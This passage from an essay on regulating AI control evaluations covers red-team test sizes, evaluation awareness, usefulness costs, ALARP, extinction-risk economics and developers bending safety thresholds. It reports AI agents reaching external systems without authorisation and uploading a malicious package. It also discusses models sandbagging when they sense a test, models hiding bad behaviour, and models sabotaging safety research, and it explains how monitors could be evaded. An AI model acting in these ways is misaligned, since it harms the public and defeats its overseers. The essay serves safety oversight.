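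The regulator can reduce false failures by using a larger test and allowing a few successes. In every row below, a system exactly at the 1% limit has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Successes allowed | Campaigns | Chance that a system at 0.5% fails | Chance that a system at 0.1% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 78% | 26% |
| 2 | 628 | 61% | 3% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 43% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 23% | Negligible |
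| 20 | About 2,900 | 6% | Negligible |

Each test protects the public equally well against a system at the limit, but safe systems are much more likely to pass the larger tests. For a limit of 0.1%, each test needs about ten times as many campaigns, so the test in the last row would require about 29,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* similarly uses both error rates to calculate the test size for a system expected to have about half the permitted failure rate.

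Since developers suffer most from false failures, they have a good reason to pay for larger tests. A regulator could fix the 5% figure and let each developer choose a row, as long as the developer chooses before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer whose system had just failed the 299-campaign test could extend the test and switch to the row that allows two successes.

Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by chance. A system at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14. The regulator should therefore count failed tests, including private rehearsals of the official test, and demand stronger results after each failure.

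If the developer repairs a safeguard after a successful attack, the count of failed campaigns should start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse it can make the software. If a red team succeeds in its 250th campaign and then fails in 49 more against the repaired system, the developer can count only those 49, not the 249 failed campaigns before the repair.

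### Doubts that more campaigns cannot remove

The calculations so far assume that the test is sound. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubts were now about whether the test set-up and scoring method could be trusted. For example, if scorers overlook half of a red team's successes, 2,995 campaigns with no recorded successes support a limit of only 0.2%.

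In their earlier paper, they suggest a cautious way to handle an uncertain assumption, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. For a control evaluation, this gives

chance of success ≤ chance that the test misleads + success rate supported by the test

If there is a 1% chance that the test is badly misleading, this upper bound stays above 1% even after 30,000 clean campaigns. To support a pass mark of 0.1% in this way, the regulator would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the test was sound, which few people could honestly say about a new kind of test.

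One reason for doubt is that the red team may be less capable than the system. Kaur measures how much evidence a failed attack provides by comparing how often the same procedure would succeed against safe and unsafe systems. If a red team would defeat weak safeguards in 90% of campaigns and strong ones in 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the safeguards are weak by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts might need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence about a rare harm. A red team that could never defeat either weak or strong safeguards would provide no evidence, however often it failed.

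Regulators could test a red team's skill by asking it to attack safeguards with known weaknesses. This would expose an incompetent team, but it could not show that the team would think of every attack a very capable AI system might.

The system may also recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it in both open and proprietary models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

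A control evaluation can still work when the system knows it is being tested, because the red team is openly making it attack. The danger is that the system attacks half-heartedly, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one policy once it infers that it is under test, all its results together can reveal no more than that policy does. Running a thousand feeble attacks could then provide no more information than running one.

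Evaluators cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested just by counting how often it mentions a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that a single overall rate is unreliable because models have different ideas about what kind of test they are in, and these ideas affect their behaviour differently. It recommends reporting each kind of awareness separately. Evaluators can also alter a model's internal activity so that it behaves more as it would in real use, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites some success with this. But the regulator would then be testing an altered model and would need evidence that the results apply to the one on sale.

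Even a perfect test covers only the setup the red team attacked. Afterwards, the developer may update the model, connect it to new tools or replace a monitor, and customers may give the model work that nobody anticipated.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Real use provides another kind of evidence. In 2026, AI agents reached external systems without authorisation on several occasions. In two incidents already described, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository.

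These incidents are strong evidence against very low estimates of the probability of this kind of failure. If each of 20 deployments had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing such an incident, the chance of two or more incidents in a year would be about 1 in 5,000. Even with 200 deployments, it would be under 2%.

The two incidents are not enough to calculate a rate, which would also require the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Both happened during tests, at least one of them a test of hacking ability, so the rate in ordinary office work could be far lower. It could also be higher if other incidents went unnoticed.

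According to MIRI's essay on reliability engineering, training a model to pass tests for bad behaviour can also train it to hide that behaviour. Fewer recorded incidents in 2027 could mean that the safeguards have improved or that failures have become harder to detect.

The incidents provide even less evidence about catastrophes. None of them caused harm on the scale that AI laws treat as catastrophic, and nobody knows what share of unauthorised intrusions would lead to such harm. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence. If 20 deployments ran for a year without one, that would support a limit of only about 14% per deployment per year. To support the previous section's limit of 1 in 100,000, the same 20 deployments would have to run for about 15,000 years without one.

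### Margins and other kinds of evidence

A regulator could leave a safety margin by requiring the test to support a limit ten times stricter than the one it needs. This would cover moderate errors, such as a scorer who misses half the successes or a red team slightly weaker than the system. The margin would be too small if an attack that nobody had thought of worked most of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why margins help less with software than with physical structures. A bridge that can bear 100 tonnes can normally bear 50, because stress increases smoothly with load. Software fails on particular combinations of events, which can't be ranked from easy to hard in the same way. Safeguards that defeat a strong red team will probably defeat a weaker one that tries the same ideas, but they might fail against a weaker one that tries a different idea.

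The regulator could ask for other evidence, such as the developer's record with earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and an observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe systems, there is still an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Combining this record with a long test without failures makes a stronger case than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

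Separate pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Two red teams with similar training could likewise miss the same attack. A regulator would learn more from evidence that could be wrong for a different reason, such as an inspection of the system's permissions.

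*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes that developers state how confident they are in a safety case's whole argument. Safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, such as that a deployment poses no unacceptable risk, and attaching a probability to the claim would help developers see which doubts matter most. Experience in other fields suggests keeping these probabilities modest. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses putting the probability of accidents low enough to authorise operation are "so often wrong", and he does not attribute this to bad intent.

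Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for starting at deployment. In their example of a better one, the developer shows how it controlled each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also oppose a suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators turn safety arguments into hard standards, because they think a safety case should change as circumstances do.

That objection applies to a pass mark, which is a hard standard. But a regulator can revise a pass mark as testing improves. Without any fixed standard, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the regulator had treated two developers alike.

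Evidence of careful development is also hard to turn into a probability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found "little hard evidence" of how much recommended software practices improve the chance of success. They were astonished that engineers who rely on IEC 61508 could not agree on what compliance proves about a system. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative arguments and would have a "risk owner" decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. If the risk owner works for the developer, the public needs someone independent to check that decision.

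### Approval in stages

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini mention setting looser requirements for some systems, at least when they first enter service. Officials would then openly decide how much risk to accept, instead of overstating what the evidence could prove.

An AI regulator could combine a looser pass mark with tighter limits on what the system may do. The pass mark of 0.1% assumed a 0.1 chance that a successful attempt would cause the prohibited harm. If restricted permissions cut that chance to 0.01, the same yearly limit allows a success rate of 1%:

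1/100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 1%

If the system had not changed and the campaigns also represented the wider use, the developer could then start with 299 clean campaigns and run the other 2,696 before asking for wider permissions. If the restrictions worked as well as the regulator assumed, the public would face no more risk in the first stage than in the second.

A first stage without failures should not be enough to move a system to the next stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a system that has run for three months without a failure has only an even chance of running for another three without one, and a system intent on subversion might wait until it had more access. Early use is better at revealing ordinary problems, such as frequent false alarms or reviewers who cannot keep up.

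### Approvals that expire

An approval should end when the developer makes a major change, such as replacing the model or removing a safeguard. Small changes can also add up, which is another reason for the expiry dates suggested earlier. A short test after a small update could catch a gross failure, but it would not be enough to justify renewing a strict approval, because 30 campaigns without a successful attack would rule out only success rates above about 10%.

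Frequent renewal also makes false failures more likely. A system with a tenth of the permitted success rate has a 74% chance of passing one zero-success test, but only a 30% chance of passing four in a row. With the larger test that allows two successes, its chance of passing all four would be about 90%. Without larger tests, good systems would keep failing renewal by chance and going out of service, and hospitals or companies that relied on them would press the regulator to ignore the results. Renewal does protect the public from lucky passes, because a system at the limit that passed once has only about a 1 in 20 chance of passing again.

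## How much usefulness should count against a given risk?

Approving an AI system means accepting some risk in exchange for the work it does. A regulator that cared only about safety would reject every application, because a system that is switched off cannot subvert anything. The regulator therefore needs to know how much work the system can still do under the safeguards, and how much of that work is worth giving up to make subversion less likely.

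### Measuring usefulness

The simplest measure is the share of tasks completed. Evaluators give the system a sample of its ordinary work, once without the safeguards and once with them. If it completes 900 tasks the first time and 720 the second, it keeps 80% of its usefulness. This measure counts every task equally, although the 180 lost tasks may be unusual ones worth more than the rest.

Safeguards also take time. A day's delay may make a fraud alert worthless but leave a report as useful as ever. Human review also takes up staff time. If a system takes 2,000 actions a day, a monitor flags 3% of them, and each flag takes ten minutes to check, reviewers spend ten hours a day on flags.

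Monitoring also uses computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used an amount equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.

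With a 20% overhead, a developer with a fixed supply of computing would get 100/120, or about 83%, of the work it got before, a loss of about 17% rather than 20%. A developer that can buy more computing could spend more money and get the same amount of work done. The Next Web also reports a spokesperson's comment that the figure reflects internal research, so monitoring customers' use could add more or less overhead.

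The figure probably leaves out much of the lost usefulness. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, so a false alarm that takes longer to rule out stops legitimate work. Help Net Security reports that stricter security for research environments caused significant costs and delays, and that many workloads were still on hold.

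A test that samples only permitted tasks would miss some losses of usefulness. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. Other customers who wanted to use the model to defend their networks would have to wait, and a test of only the tasks open to them would not count that delay.

However evaluators measure usefulness, the developer must use the same settings for that test as for the red team's attacks. Otherwise it could set a monitor to flag almost everything during the attacks, then relax it for the usefulness test.

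### Three setups and three rules

Suppose a developer could run the same system in any of three ways:

| Setup | Attack success rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 95% |
| B | 1% | 80% |
| C | 0.2% | 50% |

With a fixed limit of 1% on the attack success rate, B and C both pass, and the developer would presumably choose B because it is more useful. A setup just over the limit, with a 1.1% attack success rate and 95% usefulness, would fail even though many people would prefer it to B.

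A regulator could instead weigh costs against benefits, with no limit at all. Moving from A to B gives up 15 percentage points of usefulness and cuts the chance of a successful attack by 4 percentage points. That is worthwhile if a success costs more than

15 ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = 375

times as much as losing one point of usefulness. Moving from B to C gives up another 30 points for a much smaller cut in risk, so it is worthwhile only if a success costs more than

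30 ÷ (0.01 − 0.002) = 3,750 points.

Above 25,000 points, even C does more harm than good, so the developer should leave the system off. These figures assume that the system will attempt subversion. If the chance of an attempt is 0.1, each figure is ten times as high.

If one point of usefulness is worth $1 million a year, a successful attack that did $1 billion of damage would equal a loss of 1,000 points, and the regulator would choose B. If only one successful attack in ten did that much damage, the average loss would be 100 points and the regulator would choose A, even though the red team defeats it 1 time in 20. Many people would find that choice hard to accept, particularly those who would suffer the damage and get none of the benefit.

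The third rule combines a limit with the British ALARP duty. B meets the limit, so the regulator starts there and asks whether the cost of moving to C would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its nuclear inspectors started from factors suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. A cost could be up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, about 2 times for low risks to the public and about 10 times for high ones. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, issued in October 2025 by ONR, Britain's present nuclear regulator, repeats these figures.

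With a factor of 2, the developer would have to adopt C once a success counted as a loss of 1,875 points. With a factor of 10, the threshold would be 375 points. The next table assumes that the developer picks the most useful setup it is allowed to use.

| Cost of a success, in points of usefulness | Fixed 1% limit | Costs against benefits | Limit plus ALARP, factor of 2 | Limit plus ALARP, factor of 10 |
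|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | B | A | B | B |
| 1,000 | B | B | B | C |
| 2,500 | B | B | C | C |
| 5,000 | B | C | C | C |

A regulator using ALARP would also have to say whether switching the system off counts as a safety measure. If it does, a factor of 10 would require switching C off once a success caused 2,500 points of harm, even though C's benefits would still be ten times its expected harm. It seems better to apply the duty only to how the developer runs the system, and to use the limit to decide whether the developer may run it at all.

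### How much would ALARP demand?

A surprisingly small amount of usefulness may be enough to outweigh a given risk. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Using 2003 values, including about £1.34 million for each death, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating the risk at £9,283. It thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than 10 times the benefit, so the most it might have to spend is about £93,000.

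The same method applies to setups B and C. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 0.1, and a successful attempt has a 0.1 chance of killing 50 people. Moving from B to C then cuts the yearly risk of those deaths from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. At HSE's value for a death, this reduction is worth about £5,300 a year. Even if this is multiplied by 10, the developer would have to make the change only if losing 30 points of usefulness cost it less than about £53,000 a year. The loss would be greater than that for almost any commercial system.

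For a harm of this size, the limit would protect the public and ALARP would add little except cheap improvements. ALARP matters more when the possible harm is much larger. If a success could kill 5 million people and the other figures stayed the same, the developer might have to give up £5.3 billion a year.

These sums also depend on the two guessed probabilities. HSE warns that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and that a cost only slightly above the limit is then not a compelling reason to reject a safety measure, unless the company has used the most cautious values. The uncertainty is greater for AI, where setting both probabilities to 1 would raise the £53,000 to £5.3 million. A developer that wants to reject a safeguard because of its cost should have to use values from the cautious end of the range.

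British regulators restrict what a company may count as a cost. It may count lost profit and continuing losses from slower production. If work is only postponed, it may count the cost of the delay but not the full value of the work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether the company can afford the measure, so under these rules a small AI developer could not get easier treatment than a large one. The company also may not count costs that fall on other people. If a hospital lost the use of an AI system, the developer could count the fees it lost but not the hospital's losses.

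A company also cannot use such a calculation to reject established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. If most AI developers adopted monitoring that required 20% more computing, a regulator could treat that as the norm and reject the argument that it was too expensive. There is little established practice in AI control so far, and ONR says that good practice is only a starting point when a risk is new.

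The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* records complaints from nuclear companies that, under the British approach, nobody knows when they have provided enough evidence, which can lead to overcautious decisions that increase other risks or reduce benefits. AI developers would probably have the same complaint. A clear upper limit on risk would not remove it, since the complaint is about risks below the limit.

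ALARP cannot replace the limit, though, because a developer may have done everything reasonable and still have a dangerous system. ONR accepts that a risk can be unacceptable even when a company has met its ALARP duty. In British spaceflight licensing, the applicant must reduce the risk as far as is reasonable, and the regulator must also find the remaining risk acceptable, according to the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*.

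### Growth against extinction

Valuing each death at a fixed sum makes less sense when everyone might die. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones modelled how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

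yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. For an average American, Jones puts it at about 6, or $250,000 against $40,000. At first, another year of AI costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings 10%, so it is worth having. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each further rise in income. The value of a year of life therefore goes up, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

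How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value:

| What each doubling of consumption adds to welfare | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Under the first assumption, which economists call log utility, people never stop gaining much from more wealth, so the value of a year of life rises slowly and they must become 55 times richer before it reaches 10. Under the other two assumptions, welfare has a ceiling. Even if AI made consumption infinite at once, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most about 7% under the second assumption and about 2.6% under the third. Under an assumption very close to log utility, it should accept a risk of up to 93%.

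The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a loss worth 12% of a year's consumption and a gain worth 10%, so society should stop immediately, whichever assumption it makes. Under log utility, doubling the yearly risk cuts the total risk society should accept from 33% to zero. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and nobody has good enough evidence to choose between them.

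If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable one-time risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% under the second assumption and from 1.9% to 26.5% under the third. It would rise because the ceiling on consumption does not limit the value of longer lives, and because people can trade a lower chance of dying from disease directly against a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe.

Jones leaves out some reasons for caution. Waiting might reduce the risk, and society could still have most of the growth later. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than he calculates.

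People would also have good reasons to disagree about the trade. In the model, the poor gain most from growth, so they should accept more risk than the rich. A regulator in a wealthy country might therefore reject a system that many people in poorer countries would want. Or a wealthy developer might gamble with everyone's lives, even though few people as rich as its owners should want to take that risk.

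The model is a useful check on claims about benefits, though it gives no pass mark. Even if AI as a whole transforms the economy, a developer can count only the benefit its own system adds. If one deployment raised growth by 0.01 percentage points, the same rule would allow an extinction risk of at most 0.01% ÷ 6, or about 1 in 60,000 per year. That is roughly 1,700 times looser than Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, but far stricter than the 1% a year acceptable under the model for AI as a whole.

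In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much people should pay to reduce the risk, which is closer to the choice between setups A, B and C. Ordinary valuations of safety imply that a person would give up $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). Some scenarios justify spending over 20% of GDP.

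This result supports giving up a good deal of usefulness for safety, but only if the safeguards work. The right amount depends on how much risk each dollar removes. A costly monitor that a capable system could easily evade would not be worth buying, no matter how large the danger.

### Careless rivals and faster safety research

Developers can also argue that regulators should accept more risk if a less careful company would release a similar system anyway, because refusing to approve a careful developer's system might then make the world more dangerous.

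Approving a system can reduce total risk if it draws customers from a riskier rival. Suppose the rival's system has an attack success rate of 5% and the applicant's has 2%, and that the risk from each is proportional to how much people use it. Each customer who switches to the applicant's system adds 60% less risk. But if the applicant attracts new customers and the rival loses none, total risk rises. Approval reduces total risk only if more than 40% of the use of the applicant's system would otherwise have gone to the rival, so the applicant should have to show where its customers would come from.

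But every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each win approval at 2% instead of 1% on the grounds that the other four are careless, the total risk doubles without any company replacing another. Koessler and colleagues warned of this when they discussed whether to count competitors' systems in the baseline. A regulator, unlike a single company, can avoid the problem by holding all five to the same limit.

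The argument is stronger when the rivals are in other countries. A government that expected a hostile power to gain a decisive military advantage within months might reasonably deploy a system it would otherwise reject. But it should rely on its own intelligence agencies to assess the threat, because the applicant profits from exaggerating it.

Companies can also be cautious under competition. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying it "incurred great cost" in strengthening its safeguards. The pause followed an embarrassing attack by its own agents, and smaller-scale training continued, so it does not show that a company would wait a year while its rivals moved ahead.

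A developer may also argue that its system will speed up safety research, and so reduce later risks by more than it adds now. This would be a strong reason if the system were trustworthy. But if it had bad aims, it might deliberately do the research badly, or produce methods that make unsafe systems look safe. The benefit is therefore least certain when the system has bad aims, which is the case control evaluations are designed for. Jones makes a similar point about growth, arguing that an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

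Safety research rarely requires a public release, either. A developer could use the system for that work in a restricted setting and apply for wider use later. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it prioritized moving safety and alignment work into its more secure environments. Internal use is also risky, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but far fewer people would have access to the system, and the developer could stop it without cutting off customers.

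Both arguments also leave out who benefits and who bears the risk. The developer's owners and customers get most of the benefit if a release goes well, but people with no stake in the company or its product may die if it goes badly. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would shift some of the risk to them, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

### Should the regulator weigh benefits at all?

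ONR considers the wider public interest, but it currently believes it has no authority to take account of matters such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". An AI regulator could likewise set a limit on risk and leave each developer to decide whether a system that meets that limit is worth running.

Leaving developers to judge usefulness has practical advantages. They know more than officials about what their systems can do, and they have no reason to deploy one that nobody wants. A regulator that weighed benefits would have to judge whether a system was likely to help cure cancer, and most applicants would soon claim that theirs was. Experts in testing safeguards would have no special skill in judging such claims.

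Revenue would be a poor measure of an AI system's usefulness. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators, unusually, worked out an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has a good safety record, and measured benefits by company revenue. For AI, that measure would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use for free. It would also rank a profitable system for writing advertisements above a cheap one for diagnosing rare diseases.

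The main objection to ignoring benefits is that somebody must represent the people who lose out when the regulator rejects a system. The public will blame the regulator if an approved system causes a disaster, but nobody will know whose lives a rejected system would have saved. Officials who are held accountable only for accidents are therefore likely to be too strict.

Koessler and colleagues suggest considering benefits when the risk limit is set, rather than in every case. A technology with greater benefits may deserve a looser limit, but an applicant that exceeds the limit cannot then use its system's benefits as a justification. A legislature could set one limit for AI in general and perhaps a looser one for a narrow class such as medical research, with conditions that restrict the system to that work. Without such conditions, developers would describe general-purpose systems as medical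 ones to qualify for the looser limit.

Under this arrangement the regulator would still measure usefulness, because it needs to judge under ALARP whether a further safeguard would sacrifice too much for the safety it adds. It should count losses to patients and other users as well as the developer's lost profit, which is all that British practice counts. Otherwise a developer that made little money from a hospital system might have to make it much less useful for a small gain in safety.

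An emergency such as a pandemic might still justify going over the limit. An elected minister could then grant a temporary exemption and publish the estimated risk and the reasons for accepting it. Ministers may yield to lobbying more easily than regulators do, so each exemption should expire within months unless the legislature votes to extend it.

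## Could developers fit the threshold to safeguards they already have?

Yes, they could. A developer that has spent heavily on a system wants it to pass, and may have some influence over the limit, the assumptions, the test and any later change to the rules. A small shift in one of these can turn a fail into a pass without any improvement to the safeguards. Nobody has to lie, because people tend to find arguments convincing when they support the answer they want.

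### Four ways to turn a fail into a pass

In the hypothetical evaluation from earlier sections, the red team succeeded in 2 of 100 campaigns. If the chance of an attempt and the chance of harm are both 0.1, the yearly risk is 2 in 10,000. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the system fails by a factor of two. The developer could close that gap in any of these ways:

| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
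| The limit, once the result is known | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| An assumption (the chance of an attempt) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The red team, which gets less time | 2 successes in 100 | 1 success in 100 |
| The rule, once it blocks a release | Every system must meet the limit | A system may exceed it if a rival's is riskier |

The safeguards are the same in every row. A developer could also lower each of the three probabilities by a quarter, which would bring the yearly risk down to 0.84 in 10,000, a passing result. Experts could honestly disagree about each probability by more than a quarter, so a reviewer who checked the estimates one at a time might accept all three.

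A change that helps the developer can still be correct, since 0.05 may be the better estimate. The concern is that the developer might not have made the same change if it had made approval harder. Outsiders can rarely tell from one revision, but several revisions give them some evidence. If honest corrections were equally likely to help or hurt the developer, five in a row would all help it only 1 time in 32.

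### What fixing the limit in advance can do

In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues outline, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable during planning, before it analyses any risks. This prevents the first kind of fitting, because a company can't argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable if it exceeds a limit fixed in advance. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to make that argument.

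But a fixed limit also gives companies more reason to report a low estimate, because the estimate now decides the outcome. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Estimates of subversion risk are very uncertain. In an earlier example, reasonable-looking assumptions gave yearly risks from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. A developer with that much room to choose its assumptions has little need to dispute the limit.

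Setting the limit before the result is known is still worthwhile. A regulator can investigate a claim that attempts are rare by asking for logs or running more tests, but it has far fewer ways to check a claim, made afterwards, that 2 in 10,000 was always tolerable.

Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a risk into steps and having a different group estimate each step. For subversion, one group could estimate the chance of an attempt, another the chance of success and a third the chance of harm. No group would know whether its answer pushed the combined estimate over the limit. Someone would still have to check how the steps are related, because the system most likely to attempt subversion may also be the one most likely to succeed.

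### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Although the FAA fixes its limits in advance, Boeing won approval for the 737 MAX, an airliner with a fatal flaw. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". That classification loosened the FAA's limit by a factor of 10,000 and avoided the ban on single failures that could be catastrophic.

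The milder class depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, so many of the people checking Boeing's assumptions depended on Boeing for their jobs.

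A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, FAA analysts estimated that about 15 more such crashes could occur over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix the software. For comparison, if 5,000 aircraft each flew 90,000 hours, a failure at the limit of one per billion flight hours would cause 0.45 crashes on average. The FAA had already reminded pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people.

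Developers of AI systems make similar assumptions about the people who review alarms. If a safety case relies on staff stopping a suspicious action within five minutes, the regulator should ask how long they took in a drill held on an ordinary day with the usual number of false alarms. It should also find out whether a twenty-minute response would lead to a catastrophe, because if it would, the developer has put the failure in the wrong class.

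### Attackers that the industry thought reasonable

An industry can also influence how strong an attacker the regulator assumes. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC revised its design basis threat, the description of the attacker that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. The GAO reviewed the revision in 2006 and found the process generally logical, but noted that NRC staff had changed parts of their draft after the industry commented on it. In the GAO's view, this made the changes appear to reflect what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than the terrorist threat itself.

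The GAO did not show that the changes were wrong. Plant owners know things about their sites that threat analysts do not, and a regulator that ignored them would make avoidable mistakes. But owners may ask the NRC to remove a weapon from its description of the attacker either because terrorists are unlikely to have it or because the owners can't afford to defend against it. Only the first reason is evidence about the threat. If the NRC accepts more risk because of the second, it should do so openly and leave the description alone.

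The GAO recommended that an office other than the one assessing threats collect the industry's comments. An AI regulator could do the same when it specifies a red team. A developer that objects to a 60-day attack might have evidence that no system could work undetected for that long, or it might just want a quicker release. The people who set the attacker's strength should hear only objections of the first kind.

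### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that, at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

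The engineers were much closer. Shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. The chance of losing two or more would have been about 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, and about 1 in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

Feynman also gave an example of a limit chosen after the result. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion at all. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of a seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and that without understanding why it varied, officials couldn't know it would stop at a third next time.

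An AI developer would be reasoning the same way if a red team unexpectedly got past the first of three safeguards and the developer counted the other two as its safety margin. The margin was supposed to cover surprises, and the breach suggests that the developer does not understand its safeguards as well as it thought.

Feynman found that the standards for approving shuttle flights also became gradually less strict, because officials treated each safe flight as evidence that a known flaw was acceptable. A company that renews an AI system's approval after each quarter without an incident could loosen its standards in the same way, without ever deciding to.

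### What AI companies did when their limits began to bind

OpenAI used to promise not to release any model posing more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger (Fortune, 2025). Under the old rule, OpenAI had already scored models with their safeguards in place, so the change was smaller than it sounds.

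The same revision ended OpenAI's specific tests of how persuasive its models are, an area where recent models had already reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a respectable reason, and "medium" was not blocking any release. But the revision also removed a limit that a later model would have hit if it had reached the next level.

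The revised framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than nothing, but the last is weak. If the red team succeeds in 10% of campaigns against the other developer's safeguards, OpenAI could let the success rate against its own rise from 1% to 9% and still meet that condition. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

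Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The company had an argument for the change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on. But the old pledge was most valuable in a close race, when pausing would set a company back, and the new version no longer applies it there.

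*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers the wider industry up to late 2025. Its reviewers found that commitments had sometimes weakened without clear justification, and that developers kept discretion over key decisions. They concluded that, without more specific and binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether current practices are adequate.

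### Did OpenAI fit its highest threshold to Astra?

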